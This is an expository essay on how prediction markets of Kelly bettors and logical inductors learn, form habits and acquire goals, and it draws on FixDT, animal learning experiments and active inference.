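*Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) studies traders who follow the Kelly criterion, a rule for choosing stakes that maximizes the long-run growth rate of wealth. If a share costs m and a trader thinks the event has probability p, the trader stakes a fraction (p − m)/(1 − m) of its money on the event when p is above m, and a fraction (m − p)/m against it when p is below m. When all traders bet this way and ignore their own effect on the price, the price equals their average forecast, weighted by wealth.

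For example, suppose two traders have $50 each, and one gives an event an 80% chance while the other gives it 40%. The price is 60 cents. The 80% trader stakes half its money, $25, which buys about 42 shares. The 40% trader stakes a third of its money, about $16.67, on the other side of those shares. If the event occurs, the 80% trader ends up with $66.67, two-thirds of the total, and the 40% trader with $33.33.

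A statistician would reach the same figures, as in the example of the two programs that bet on rain. In general, a trader's share w becomes w × p/m if the event occurs and w × (1 − p)/(1 − m) if it doesn't. This is Bayes' rule, where w is the prior probability that the trader is right, p is the chance the trader gave the event, and m is the overall chance of the event.

Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 traders who started with equal wealth. Each trader had a fixed, randomly chosen forecast and bet repeatedly on an event with a true probability of 50%. After 15 rounds the event had occurred ten times, and the richest traders were those whose forecasts were near two-thirds. The spread of wealth matched the curve that Bayes' rule gives for ten successes in 15 trials.

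The market is also nearly as accurate as its best trader. Each forecast's penalty is the natural logarithm of 1/q, where q is the probability it gave to what happened. The market's total penalty exceeds any trader's by at most ln(1/w), where w is that trader's starting share of the money. With 100 traders who start with equal money, the excess is at most about 4.6, however many rounds they play. After any number of rounds, a trader's share is w × e^(L − Lᵢ), where L and Lᵢ are the total penalties of the market and the trader. No share can exceed 1, so L − Lᵢ cannot exceed ln(1/w).

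These results depend on how the traders bet. Storkey (2011), in *Machine Learning Markets*, shows that if many equally rich traders each stake everything on whichever bet looks like the best value, the price settles at their median forecast instead of their average. Storkey also considers traders whose dislike of risk makes their bets independent of their wealth. A market of such traders could not learn by shifting money between them, because winning would not give a trader more influence. The traders in a logical inductor can use any betting rule that a fast program can carry out, so their wealth need not change according to Bayes' rule.

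### How the same market forms a habit

The accuracy guarantee holds for any sequence of events, even one chosen by an adversary. It therefore holds if the event is "the motor runs" and the motor runs whenever the price is above 50 cents. If one trader forecasts 80% every day and the other 40%, whether the motor runs depends on how much money each has at the start.

| Day | Price, equal start | Motor | Price, 80% trader starts with a fifth | Motor |
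|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0¢ | runs | 48.0¢ | stays off |
| 2 | 66.7¢ | runs | 43.1¢ | stays off |
| 3 | 72.0¢ | runs | 41.1¢ | stays off |
| 4 | 75.6¢ | runs | 40.4¢ | stays off |

If the two traders start with equal money, the motor runs on the first day. This enriches the 80% trader, which expected the motor to run, and so raises the price. The price approaches 80 cents and the motor runs forever. If the 80% trader starts with only a fifth of the money, the motor stays off on the first day, the other trader grows richer, and the motor never runs. The outcome changes when the 80% trader's starting share crosses a quarter of the money.

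The calculation doesn't include whether running is good, so the robot forms the same habit whether a charger or a ledge is ahead, as long as it survives to settle its bets. It therefore fails the test of changed consequences.

The market also hasn't learned that it controls the motor. Both traders treat the motor as something the market doesn't influence. A better-informed trader could forecast that the motor will almost certainly run when the price is well above 50 cents and almost certainly stay off when the price is well below that. This trader would take money from the other two, but would profit equally from either habit.

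Many real gamblers stake only a fraction of what the Kelly criterion recommends. Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated traders who staked a fifth of the recommended amount, and the price behaved as though each past outcome counted for 4% less with every round that passed, so that an outcome 17 rounds old counted for half as much as a new one. If someone disconnected the motor, prices in such a market should adjust sooner than in one that weighed its whole history equally.

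### Exercise, effect and prediction error

The motor's habit resembles an old idea about animals. The psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed two laws of learning. Under the law of exercise, repeating a response in some situation makes the response more likely there. Under the law of effect, a response becomes more likely if good results follow it and less likely if bad results do. *Cognitive Dimension of Operant Learning* (Blaisdell, 2017) describes the experiments behind the law of effect. Thorndike shut cats in boxes that they could open by pulling a string or pressing a lever. The cats clawed and bit at everything until something worked. Over repeated trials, they gradually stopped making useless movements and escaped faster.

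The motor runs because it has run before, which resembles the law of exercise. The auction of Oesterheld and colleagues is closer to the law of effect, because a hypothesis loses money when its choice brings less than it predicted. These are only analogies, since nothing suggests that cats learn through a market of traders.

The Rescorla–Wagner rule of 1972, a standard formula for Pavlovian learning, is a closer match. It applies when an animal sees a cue such as a light and then does or doesn't get food. The strength of the animal's expectation changes by a learning rate multiplied by the prediction error, the difference between what happened and what the cues present had led the animal to expect.

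The price in a market of Kelly traders changes in the same way. Let y be 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. The formulas for wealth imply that the price m changes by k(y − m), where k is the wealth-weighted variance of the traders' forecasts divided by m(1 − m). In the example with two equally rich traders, the variance is 0.04 and m(1 − m) is 0.24, so k is 1/6. The price is 60 cents and the event occurs, so the error y − m is 0.4 and the price rises by 0.4/6, to 66.7 cents.

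The market's learning rate, k, depends on disagreement among its traders, and it falls towards zero as one trader comes to own almost everything. The habitual motor runs every day, but its price settles at 80 cents, leaving a permanent error of 20 points. In the Rescorla–Wagner rule, the rate for a given cue is fixed, so learning continues until the error disappears. The rule also adds up the expectations from all the cues present, while the market averages its traders' expectations.

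The rule does not fully explain how animals learn either. Navarro, Dwyer and Honey (2023), in *Prediction error in models of adaptive behavior*, found that rats also changed their behaviour towards a light when food came before it, and so the light predicted nothing. They concluded that animals learn how two events are related regardless of which comes first.

Experiments also show that rats can reduce an action when its outcome loses value, which a mere habit would not allow. In one that Blaisdell describes, rats learned to press a lever for food. The experimenters then paired the food with a mild toxin, away from the lever. When the rats returned to the lever, they were immediately reluctant to press it, although pressing had never made them ill. In a related experiment, rats had learned to press a lever for sugar solution and pull a chain for food pellets, or the reverse. Spoiling one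 food reduced only the action that had earned it. In most such studies, the rats had to taste the spoiled food again before their behaviour changed.

Replacing the robot's charger with a ledge is a similar test. The habitual motor keeps running. The auction switches to another hypothesis, but only after the winning one has paid for a bad result. An agent that follows FixDT can stop at once, as the rats did, if its map shows the ledge, because its utility function compares outcomes. The market of Kelly traders has nothing that makes this comparison.

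### Animals that respond at a cost

Animals don't always adjust to consequences. In Brown and Jenkins's experiments, a light came on behind a key just before a feeder delivered grain. The pigeons got the grain whether or not they pecked the key. *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* reports that 68 of the 70 pigeons pecked it anyway within 160 trials, and most first pecked it between trials 20 and 40.

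Williams and Williams (1969) then cancelled the grain whenever a pigeon pecked the lit key. The pigeons could have collected every reward by not pecking, but they kept pecking. According to *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons*, only one bird in their first experiment got more than 90% of the available food. That paper also simulates the birds with a model that combines two learning systems. With one set of parameter values, the simulated pigeons lose almost half of their 50 possible rewards per session and don't improve. With another set, the model reproduces the successful bird's behavior.

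Schwartz and Williams, in *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*, tested whether the pigeons could detect the rule by giving each bird two kinds of trial. When the key was red, pecking cancelled the food. When it was white, pecking made no difference, and the experimenters gave food as often as it came on red trials. The birds were sensitive to the rule, but it didn't stop them pecking.

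*Maintenance Of Keypecking In Pigeons By A Food Avoidance* (1973) reports a sharper test. One key colour signalled food and another signalled an electric shock, and a peck would prevent either one. The pigeons pecked when food was due and lost the food, but failed to peck when a shock was due and received the shock. Their pecking seems to have been controlled more by what the colour predicted than by what pecking achieved.

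A market can behave like this if an engineer wires the robot's beak to the price of "food is coming". Suppose the robot pecks whenever that price is above 50 cents, and pecking cancels the food. This is the backwards motor again, since food comes exactly when the price is 50 cents or lower. The price hovers around 50 cents, so the robot pecks about half the time and loses about half the food. Every trader may be predicting as accurately as it can, and none gains from keeping the robot from pecking. The resemblance to the simulated pigeons' losses is a coincidence, because with a threshold of 80 cents the robot would lose only about a fifth of the food.

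In *An approach through the looking-glass*, Hershberger (1986) tested 40 hungry chicks in a runway where the food cup moved in the same direction as the chick. For half the chicks, the cup moved half as far as they did, so they could reach it by walking towards it. For the others, it moved twice as far, so they could reach it only by walking away and letting it catch up with them. Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days.

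| What moved | Success when it moved half as far | Success when it moved twice as far |
|---|---|---|
| The cup alone | 99% | 35% |
| The cup and everything else the chick could see | 94% | 22% |

Most of the unsuccessful chicks chased the cup away again and again. One did well by walking sideways with its head up, apparently ignoring the cup until a piece of shiny tape above it came into view. But whenever it lowered its head too early, it chased the cup like the others.

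*Motivational Mechanisms and Outcome Expectancies Underlying the Approach Bias toward Addictive Substances* treats the chicks as needing to overcome a Pavlovian bias. Hershberger instead thought that a chick controls what it sees, not its muscles. It tries to make the cup loom larger, and its legs automatically reduce the gap between what it sees and what it intends to see. Reversing the effect of walking made each correction increase the error, as happens when a thermostat is wired to heat a room that is already too warm. The experiment does not settle which explanation is right, but both allow an animal to keep acting in a way that defeats its purpose. An animal can therefore be an agent in most respects and still have some responses that are no more sensitive to their results than the habitual motor is.

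### Why repelling fixed points resist learning

To do better than form habits, a market has to learn its response function, which is the real chance that the motor will run at each price. Demski points out that this would be ordinary curve-fitting if the robot could try any belief and see the resulting chance. But the robot sees only whether the motor ran. FixDT also forbids it to hold a belief that it expects to be wrong, so it can try only beliefs that it already thinks are fixed points.

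Demski therefore suggests a more modest goal, learning the attracting fixed points. With the cube-root curve ½ + ½∛(2x − 1) from the earlier account of FixDT, these are 0% and 100%, and three corrections take a belief of 0.60 to 0.97. If the motor instead follows ½ + ½(2x − 1)³, the inverse of that curve, the three fixed points are the same, but 0% and 100% now repel and 50% attracts. A belief of 0.97 falls to about 0.92, 0.79 and 0.60, and the next two corrections take it to 0.504 and then to within a millionth of 0.50. In general, a fixed point attracts if the curve is less steep there than a 45-degree line, and repels if it is steeper.

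Traders' profits depend on this difference. With the cube-root motor, a price of 97 cents makes the motor run 99% of the time. A trader that buys at 97 cents gains about 2 cents a share on average, so traders earn money by pushing the price towards $1. If the price rises from 50 to 51 cents, the motor runs 64% of the time. A trader that tries to restore the price by selling at 51 cents loses 13 cents a share on average.

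Knowing exactly where a repelling fixed point is doesn't help much either. Demski argues that a trader rich enough to hold the price there can't reliably profit, even on average. If the price is exactly 50 cents and the motor runs exactly half the time, every share is worth what it costs, so the trader's wealth goes up and down at random until it runs out. Demski describes repelling points as draining willpower. One commenter objected that such a trader should profit, because everyone who forecasts something else is wrong there, and the two did not settle the matter.

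A small example suggests where each is right. Suppose a trader with 80% of the money always forecasts 50%, and two others with 10% each always forecast 60% and 40%. The price is 50 cents. Under Kelly betting, the 60% trader gains a fifth of its money if the motor runs and loses a fifth if it doesn't. A gain followed by a loss leaves it with 96% of what it had, so the commenter is right that a mistaken trader tends to lose money at the fixed point. But suppose the motor runs on the first day. The 60% trader now has 12% of the money and the 40% trader has 8%, which raises the price to 50.4 cents. At that price the motor runs 60% of the time, as the mistaken trader forecast. The 50% trader, which was right about the fixed point, is now wrong about the motor and will tend to lose money by betting on its forecast.

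Kosoy sees nothing wrong with giving up the repelling points. This seems reasonable for a robot's motor, because an engineer can choose wiring that makes "run" and "stay off" attracting points. But nobody chooses how the rest of the world responds, and Demski warns that the attracting points may be terrible and the repelling ones wonderful. *FixDT* illustrates this with a news network whose forecasts of bank runs influence depositors. The network notices about 5% more runs than it forecasts. If it honestly raises its forecast to match, runs increase and exceed the new forecast too. If the gap stays at 5%, a forecast of 100 runs would reach about 163 after ten corrections.

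The network could publish figures 10% below its honest forecast. Demski objects that the published figures would no longer be probabilities in any useful sense, and that viewers who noticed the bias could add the 10% back.

### A false hypothesis that never loses money

A market can fail to reach even an attracting fixed point. Demski imagines a market with two hypotheses, one that is completely right about how the world responds to beliefs and another that moves every belief halfway towards a bad fixed point. If the false hypothesis has enough weight, it can remove the good fixed point from the market. The market then settles at the bad fixed point, where both hypotheses make the same correct forecast, so no evidence counts against the false one.

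The motor example shows how large a share of the money the informed trader needs for this. Suppose the charger is ahead, so running the motor is good and leaving it off is bad. The informed trader forecasts by the cube-root curve, and the false trader always forecasts half the current price. If each has half the money, their average forecast equals the price only when the price is zero. The motor then stays off, as both traders forecast, so neither gains anything and the robot never learns that it could have driven to the charger.

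If the false trader has only 30% of the money, the market also has a fixed point at about 73 cents, and FixDT selects it because the robot's goal is to reach the charger. The motor then runs 89% of the time. Each time it runs, the false trader loses half its money, because it gave the event half the probability that the market did. The good fixed point moves towards $1 as the false trader gets poorer. With this pair of traders, the false trader keeps its money forever if it starts with more than 40% of the total, but will probably lose nearly everything if it starts with less.

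Demski compares this fault to the one in decision markets, where nobody can test a bet about an action that isn't taken. One commenter replied that every learner has this problem. If doing a handstand under a full moon with a burning banknote between your toes would create utopia, you would never find out, and few people would count that as a fault in your reasoning. Demski largely agreed and suggested that the difficulty may be unavoidable. But the robot's failure is less excusable, because starting its own motor is among the first things a robot should try. It doesn't try because one trader had too much money at the start, even though another trader already had the right answer.

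The same commenter proposed a way of exploring. If a robot's beliefs imply that corrections push outwards everywhere around some region, then the region must contain a repelling fixed point. The robot can go where it expects the point to be, and if it is wrong, it can revise its beliefs and look again. This would find fixed points whose existence the robot's beliefs already imply. It would not help the robot in the last example, because its market as a whole believes that zero is the only fixed point.

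### Finding out which switch works

Kosoy's comment on *FixDT* also sketches a case where learning succeeds. A robot observes two switches, A and B, each either up or down. It controls one of them through the cube-root curve, and the other is up or down with equal probability. The robot doesn't know which switch it controls, so it gives equal weight to the two hypotheses.

We can read the hypotheses as Kelly traders. Trader A forecasts that switch A will respond to the market's price and that switch B will be up half the time. Trader B forecasts the same with the switches swapped. If trader A has a share w of the money, the price x of "switch A will be up" must satisfy x = w × f(x) + (1 − w) × ½, where f is the cube-root curve. The solutions are ½ and ½ ± ½w^(3/2). If the traders have equal wealth, these are about 32%, 50% and 68%, and the same three prices are possible for switch B.

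Suppose the robot controls switch A but not switch B. It wants both switches up, so it selects a price of 68% for each. At that price, A goes up 85% of the time, while B still goes up half the time. On the first day there is a 43% chance that A is up and B is down, which favours trader A, and a 7% chance of the opposite. Otherwise both switches end up in the same position and neither trader gains. The table shows the prices if A is up and B is down on each of the first two days.

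| | Trader A's share | Price of "A up" | Price of "B up" | Real chance of A up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 68% | 68% | 85% |
| After one day | 85% | 89% | 53% | 96% |
| After two days | 95% | 96% | 51% | 99% |

The robot learns that it controls A and gains control of A at the same time. As trader A grows richer, the market's fixed points for A move towards certainty, and those for B converge towards 50%. Bad luck on the first day could shift money away from trader A, but the mistake would not last, because the market would come to give B a high probability of going up while B still went down half the time.

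With the cube curve, the same robot would learn nothing. The equation for A has only one solution, 50%, unless trader A has all the money. The same is true for B. At 50%, both traders make the same forecast, two fair coins, so no observation can favour one trader over the other, even though one of the switches would respond to a more confident belief.

This is the best evidence that a market can discover its own actuators instead of having a designer list them. Unlike in the habitual motor, the traders' forecasts depend on the price, so they represent the possibility of control. The result also depends on the preference for having the switches up, because 50% is a fixed point for both switches with the cube-root curve too, and a robot that selected it would learn no more than the robot with the cube curve.

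In this small case, standard results about Bayes' rule imply that trader A will end up with almost all the money, because one of the two hypotheses is exactly right and their forecasts still clearly differ at the prices the robot selects. Neither condition is likely to hold for a robot in an ordinary room. Most of its traders would be only roughly right, and some would behave like the false trader that pushes the price towards zero. The robot's choice of price also determines what evidence it gets, so a theorem that takes the evidence as given can show that the market will be accurate about the motor without showing that the motor will ever run.

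A useful theorem would assume many traders, none exactly right, and state how much money the misleading ones can have before the robot loses access to a good attracting fixed point. *FixDT* contains no such theorem. Demski sketches the pessimistic argument without proving impossibility, and leaves the problem of learning to future work. Demski also leaves to future work combining FixDT with bounded inductive rationality, in whose auctions a hypothesis must pay to keep others from being tested.

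A simulation would be easier than a proof. A programmer could give a robot ten motors, connect only three of them to the market's prices, and start the market with hundreds of traders whose maps are mostly wrong. Repeating the run with different starting wealth would show how often the market identifies the three connected motors. Disconnecting one of them halfway through would show whether the market can also learn that it no longer controls that motor.

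## Where the goals of such a market would come from

A market that has learned which motor it controls still needs a reason to run it. Accuracy can't be that reason, because "the motor will run" and "the motor will stay off" would each come true if the market predicted it. FixDT uses a utility function outside the market to choose between the two. Several researchers have instead tried to find the preference in the market's own beliefs.

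*An informal definition of goals for embedded agents* treats goals as a kind of prediction. Under its definition, an agent's goals are events that it considers likely, but only if it acts to make them happen. *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* gives the example of a person who expects to drink a glass of water, for whom "I will be hydrated" is a goal. "I will freeze" is not a goal, because the person doesn't expect to freeze, even though it depends on what they do.

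This definition can identify goals only once the forecast exists. A robot would have falling as a goal if it confidently expected to drive over a ledge, and stopping as a goal if it expected to stop. The definition doesn't explain why a market would settle on one forecast rather than the other.

### Goals as beliefs held too high

Active inference, the theory that brains act to make their predictions true, suggests how a predictor could have goals. The agent expects something good more strongly than the evidence supports and doesn't revise this expectation, so it can remove the mismatch with what it observes only by acting. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum explain in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* how this answers the "dark room problem", which asks why an agent that minimises prediction errors doesn't stay in a dark room where nothing surprises it. If the agent keeps expecting a full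 stomach, hunger causes prediction errors that it can remove only by leaving the room to eat.

Richard Ngo tests this idea with the example of a runner who has a race next month. The runner has a 36% chance of winning with training and 4% without it. The runner currently expects to train with probability 25%, so the chance of winning is 0.25 × 0.36 + 0.75 × 0.04, or 12%. The runner's belief about training is self-fulfilling, like the robot's belief about its motor. Now suppose the runner's goal is a fixed belief that the chance of winning is 28%. If p is the chance of training, the beliefs are consistent only if 0.04 + 0.32p = 0.28, which makes p 75%.

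The raised belief has made the runner more likely to train, and its effect depends on the consequences of training. If overtraining became harmful enough to swap the 36% and the 4%, the same goal would lower the chance of training to 25%. But Ngo finds two faults with this.

The runner should be certain to train, because someone who wants to win and has nothing to weigh against winning gains nothing from a 25% chance of staying at home. The 75% chance of training comes from the arbitrary choice of 28% as the goal. A goal of 20% would have given a 50% chance of training.

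A goal set too high also distorts other beliefs. If the runner fixes the chance of winning at 60%, some other belief has to change, because even being certain to train would give only a 36% chance. The runner might come to believe that training raises the chance to 60%, or that the chance is 60% with or without training. In the second case, the goal no longer gives any reason to train.

Even an attainable goal can cause this kind of damage. Suppose the runner raises the chance of winning from 12% to 28% and otherwise changes the probabilities as little as possible. The chance of training then rises only to 34%, but the estimated chance of winning with training rises from 36% to 62%. The whole change goes into training only if something holds fixed the estimated chances of winning with and without training.

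In a market, an informed trader could hold them. Suppose a second trader always moves the market's probability of winning to 28%, and the runner trains with exactly the probability that the market assigns. The two traders' demands are compatible, so unless training is already certain or impossible, their corrections lead to a 75% chance of training, however the money is divided between them. If the second trader instead aims for 60% and has half the money, the market settles on certain training and a 48% chance of winning. The real chance is 36%, so the second trader loses money on average. Paying traders for accuracy therefore weakens goals that the market cannot meet. It does not weaken the modest goal of 28%, because that forecast is correct when the chance of training is 75%.

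*Understanding Agency through Markov Blankets* gives a human example of the corruption. Someone who sees themselves as successful considers applying to a prestigious university. Rejection would threaten that self-image, so they decide that the courses aren't very interesting and apply somewhere easier. They have protected one belief by changing another, without becoming any more successful. The example is psychologically plausible, which may count in favour of active inference as a description of people, but it makes active inference look like a poor way to choose.

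### When other people can correct for the bias

Demski's *FixDT* applies the same idea to public beliefs, using the example of a news network that forecasts bank runs. About 5% more runs occur than the network publicly forecasts, so it publishes figures 10% below its honest forecasts. If each week's honest forecast is the previous week's total, starting at 100, the network first publishes 90. About 94 or 95 runs follow, so it next publishes 85. By the tenth week, the total has fallen to about 57.

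This works only until viewers learn the policy and correct for it, after which runs again grow by 5% a week. A simple motor would not correct for the policy, but other traders could, because anyone who knows that a price is too high can profit by selling. The network also has to store its actual forecast in order to take 10% off it, so it already stores its beliefs separately from its goal.

### Replies from active inference

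Researchers in active inference have answers to both of Ngo's objections, but the answers change what a goal is. In newer versions of the theory, the agent has a "preference distribution", which assigns high probability to the outcomes it wants. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) describes how the agent measures the gap between this distribution and the outcomes it predicts. If a plan gives outcome s the probability Q(s), and the preference distribution gives it C(s), the gap is the sum of Q(s) × ln(Q(s)/C(s)) over all outcomes. The agent also adds a term for uncertainty about what its observations will reveal, which is zero if the runner will see the result clearly.

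The table applies this formula to the race. A lower score is better.

| Preferred chance of winning | Score with training | Score without training | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0.19 | 0.04 | don't train |
| 28% | 0.02 | 0.20 | train |
| 99% | 2.30 | 4.25 | train |

With a preference of 28%, a runner who picks the plan with the better score trains for certain, so the arbitrary 75% disappears. With a preference of 12%, however, the runner avoids training, because winning too often would also be a mismatch. Sharper preferences remove this problem. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) proves that as the preference distribution concentrates on the most rewarding states, the plan with the best score maximises expected reward.

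Storing the preferences separately also prevents the corruption of other beliefs. Junker and colleagues point out that standard versions keep what the agent has learned about the world in two tables of probabilities and its preferred outcomes in a third. They imagine an agent that prefers to see red but explores a world where everything is blue. It learns to expect blue everywhere but still prefers red. They conclude that such an agent has desires as well as beliefs, as in theories of motivation that follow David Hume.

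Some researchers still describe the preferred outcomes as beliefs, because mathematically they form a probability distribution. But the agent uses them to rank its plans and doesn't revise them to match what it sees. Junker and colleagues therefore say that the theory cannot explain all of the mind with beliefs alone.

Klein objects to the older version, in which goals are only stubborn beliefs. The belief "When I am thirsty, I drink water" can drive action only if the agent doesn't revise it, since otherwise a long thirst would count as evidence against it. But an agent that learns the water is contaminated ought to revise it. A commenter on *irrationality as a defense mechanism for reward hacking* replies that only the deepest predictions, such as those about body temperature, are fixed, and that other predictions are more like preferences the more slowly they change. This leaves room for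 values to change. But a prediction that changes slowly in response to evidence will also fade when its goal is hard to reach but still worth having.

A rival method called control as inference also avoids the corruption. According to *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021), it keeps an accurate model of the world and adds a separate variable that represents success. The agent then assumes it succeeded and infers what it probably did. The runner's chance of training and winning is 9%, and the total chance of winning is 12%, so a runner who imagines having won infers a 75% chance of having trained. This figure happens to match the earlier one, but it depends on the initial 25% chance of training. If the runner used each answer as the new starting belief, the chance of training would rise to 96% and then 99.6%. *On the Relationship Between Active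 Inference and Control as Inference* (2020) says that active inference has no such variable and instead biases the model itself towards valued observations. That description fits the race example better than it fits the agents with three tables.

In a market, a separate preference distribution would serve the same purpose as the utility function in FixDT. No trader sets it, and no observation shows it to be wrong. Torresan and colleagues treat how to specify it as an open question.

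### Drives and anchors

Ngo's own proposal replaces goals fixed at a value with "drives", each of which pulls a belief upwards with some force. Evidence acts as an "anchor" that pulls beliefs towards what the agent has observed, and the beliefs settle where the forces balance. In the race example, a drive pulls up the belief in winning. The figures of 36% and 4% hardly move, because evidence anchors them. The predicted chance of training can rise almost to 100%, because any prediction would make itself true and so nothing anchors it.

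In a small example market, one trader, the drive, again pushes any belief in winning toward 60%, but now has only a small share of the money. An informed trader has the rest and holds the estimates near 36% and 4%. The chance of training still climbs to 100%. If the drive has 10% of the money, the belief in winning settles at 38.4% instead of the true 36%. If it has 1%, the belief settles at 36.24%, and if it has 0.1%, at 36.02%. A drive with less money therefore distorts beliefs less and still makes training certain, but it takes longer. Going from a 25% to a 99% chance of training takes about 1,200 corrections with 1% of the money and about 12,000 with 0.1%.

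Ngo credits Davidad with the idea of letting drives become arbitrarily small. Davidad called such drives "nilpotent preferences". Ngo recalls that Davidad first described an agent whose preference distribution moves ever closer to its beliefs, and later suggested representing preferences instead by arrows that show which way each state of belief should move.

In the limit, such an agent might behave like one that maximises expected utility. Suppose training raises the runner's chance of winning by 32 percentage points but lowers the chance of a restful month from 90% to 50%. One drive pulls towards winning and another towards rest, each with constant strength. If the drive towards winning is twice as strong, the net push towards training is 2 × 32 − 40 = 24, so the runner trains, as would someone who values winning twice as much as rest. If the drives are equally strong, the net push is 32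 − 40 = −8, so the runner rests, as would someone who values the two equally. Weakening both drives by the same factor changes neither choice, but weakening one faster than the other could, so Ngo warns that the drives must shrink in proportion.

The result also depends on how hard each drive pushes. Suppose two traders have equal, tiny shares of the money, and one treats winning as certain while the other treats rest as certain. Each pushes harder when its goal is less likely. Winning is less likely than rest, so the trader that wants to win has the advantage, and the runner ends up training. An agent that valued winning and rest equally would rest, because their chances add up to 0.94 without training and only 0.86 with it. Ngo hasn't specified the form of the drives, so the link with expected utility is still a conjecture.

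A weak drive may also leave the agent in a poor equilibrium. Suppose the runner's training follows the cube-root curve of the earlier motor, so that an expectation of 25% leads to training only 10.3% of the time. A drive with 1% of the money raises the next belief from 10.3% to 10.7%, and further corrections take it close to zero. FixDT would compare the equilibria and select the one in which the runner is certain to train. Ngo tentatively suggests that the agent explore hypothetical situations without interference from its current beliefs, then shift gradually towards a better equilibrium. One commenter suggested that a network with many more beliefs than a decision requires would have more ways to escape a poor equilibrium, but Ngo replied that it would also have more ways to get trapped in one.

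Ngo guesses that people's drives are desires that evolution hard-coded, and that they act on simple beliefs such as "I will feel pleasure tomorrow". Finishing a dissertation becomes a goal because the belief that one will finish it responds to the drives on simpler beliefs. This explains how a few basic desires could produce many complicated goals, but the basic desires still come from outside prediction.

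### The order of the traders as a preference

Some goals seem unlikely when people first adopt them. *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* gives the example of Olympians, who probably didn't expect a medal at the start of their lives but had a drive that kept steering them towards one. It suggests that this drive is a built-in bias towards the belief "I will win an Olympic medal", so robust that beliefs about diet and exercise adapt to it. Another proposal, from 2026, is to look for this kind of bias in the order in which a logical inductor lists its traders.

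The order of the traders matters because the algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues halves a trader's weight with each step down the list. Moving a program from twentieth place to first multiplies its weight by about 524,000. Any order still produces a logical inductor, so two inductors can both satisfy the criterion but differ in something like character. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes an agent that takes $5 every day because a rich trader bets that the $10 is worthless. On the proposal's reading, this agent has a strong preference for the $5, and reordering the traders could give it a different preference.

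The obvious objection is that any error would then count as a preference. A person who avoids a bridge because they wrongly think it will collapse doesn't necessarily prefer the longer route. A reviewer raised the related concern that the proposal considers only preferences revealed by behaviour. Its author replied that if a preference is just a concept for predicting what an agent will do, there is no other kind. The author added that if a preference caused prediction errors inside the inductor, some wealthy trader would be pushing towards the 10 and might eventually prevail.

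That reply doesn't help with the 5 and the 10. The market refunds every bet on the 10, so the agent's choice causes no prediction errors.

Changing the consequences is a better way to tell whether the agent likes the 5 or merely misjudges the alternative. If someone raised the $10 to $1,000, the agent would still take the 5 in either case. But if someone emptied the $5 envelope, a rich trader that kept forecasting $5 would lose its money, and better-informed traders would lead the agent to the 10. An agent that liked the 5 for its own sake would keep taking it. Forcing the agent to try the 10 a few times would also ruin the rich trader and change the agent's choice for good, whereas a preference for the 5 itself would survive the trial. The agent therefore seems to want money and to be mistaken about which option pays more.

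A different rich trader might always value the 5 correctly and value the 10 at a dollar less than the 5. Emptying the $5 envelope would then not change the market's choice, so the behaviour would be as insensitive to consequences as the motor's habit. The behaviour would still end after a few forced trials.

In a forum comment, IAFF User 240 treats the order in which traders are listed as a question of how well the inductor reasons. A bad order could put nonsensical strategies near the top, and listing simpler traders first might prevent this. This view fits the five-and-ten problem, where one order leads to a mistake and another avoids it. It is less helpful where two predictions would both come true, because neither is a mistake.

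### Purely predictive traders with opposite goals

In those cases the order of the traders can give the market a goal. Demski suggests in *FixDT* that beliefs have a "value component", because each belief pushes the market towards some fixed points and away from others.

Suppose a robot's motor runs when its market price is above 50 cents. One trader, the optimist, works out where running would take the robot. It forecasts a 90% chance that the motor will run if that leads to the charger, and 10% if it leads over the ledge. Another trader, the pessimist, makes the opposite forecasts. Both follow the Kelly betting rule, and the optimist starts with 60% of the money.

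With the charger ahead, the price is 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 10 = 58 cents. The motor runs, and the optimist's share of the money rises to 93%. The next day, the ledge is ahead and the price is about 16 cents, so the motor stays off and the optimist gains again. From then on, the robot drives to every charger and stops at every ledge. If someone swapped the charger and the ledge, and the traders could see the change, the robot's behaviour would change. The robot therefore passes the test of changed consequences, even though the market pays both traders only for accuracy.

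But if the optimist starts with 40%, the price with the charger ahead is 42 cents, so the motor stays off and the pessimist gains. This robot avoids chargers and drives over ledges, as long as it survives to settle its bets. It is just as sensitive to consequences. Purely predictive traders can give a robot a goal, but paying them for accuracy doesn't determine which goal.

The other proposals add something that isn't purely predictive. Traders never bet on a preference distribution. A lasting drive, or a goal that stays fixed even when the market can't meet it, needs a trader that keeps its influence despite being wrong. In the race example, a drive that has 1% of the money and bets by the Kelly rule on a 60% chance of winning would typically lose about 11% of its money per race. Someone would have to keep topping it up, and would choose the robot's goal by deciding which trader to subsidise.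 Ngo's other model, in which traders vote on what earns reward, also relies on something besides accuracy.

A simulation could test whether accuracy alone favours one goal. A programmer would build many markets from the same large set of predictive traders, listed in a different order each time, without subsidies or a utility function. Each market would control a robot among chargers and ledges, and a new robot would replace any that fell, so that survival did not decide the result. If nearly all the markets came to seek chargers, and kept doing so after the programmer had made them try the alternatives, something in prediction itself would favour that goal. The example of the optimist and the pessimist suggests instead that about as many markets would seek ledges as chargers.

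## Whether modelling other agents emerges by default

A robot on its way to a charger may meet another robot trying to reach the same one. To do well, the first robot's market has to predict the second robot, which may be predicting the first in turn. Some researchers expect a good predictor to develop models of other agents without anyone designing them in. This expectation combines three claims: that traders come to model one another, that the market comes to model agents outside it, and that the market comes to model itself because those agents are modelling it.

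A market may be able to represent other agents without any trader profiting from it. Even if modelling others is profitable, a simpler strategy might earn just as much, so that modelling never appears unless someone builds it in.

### Traders that predict other traders

A logical inductor can represent its own traders. Each trader is a program, so "trader 12 will buy this share on day 500" is a mathematical statement, and the market prices it like any other. A trader can also profit by modelling other traders. Suppose one trader pushes the price of an unproved sentence up to 70 cents on odd days, and another pushes it down to 50 cents on even days. A third trader that works out what both will do can buy at 50 cents and sell at 70, making 20 cents a share whether or not the sentence is true.

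But a trader could make the same profit by buying below 55 cents and selling above 65, a rule that doesn't refer to other traders. The price already sums up what the others are willing to pay, so a trader can often respond to the price without modelling them.

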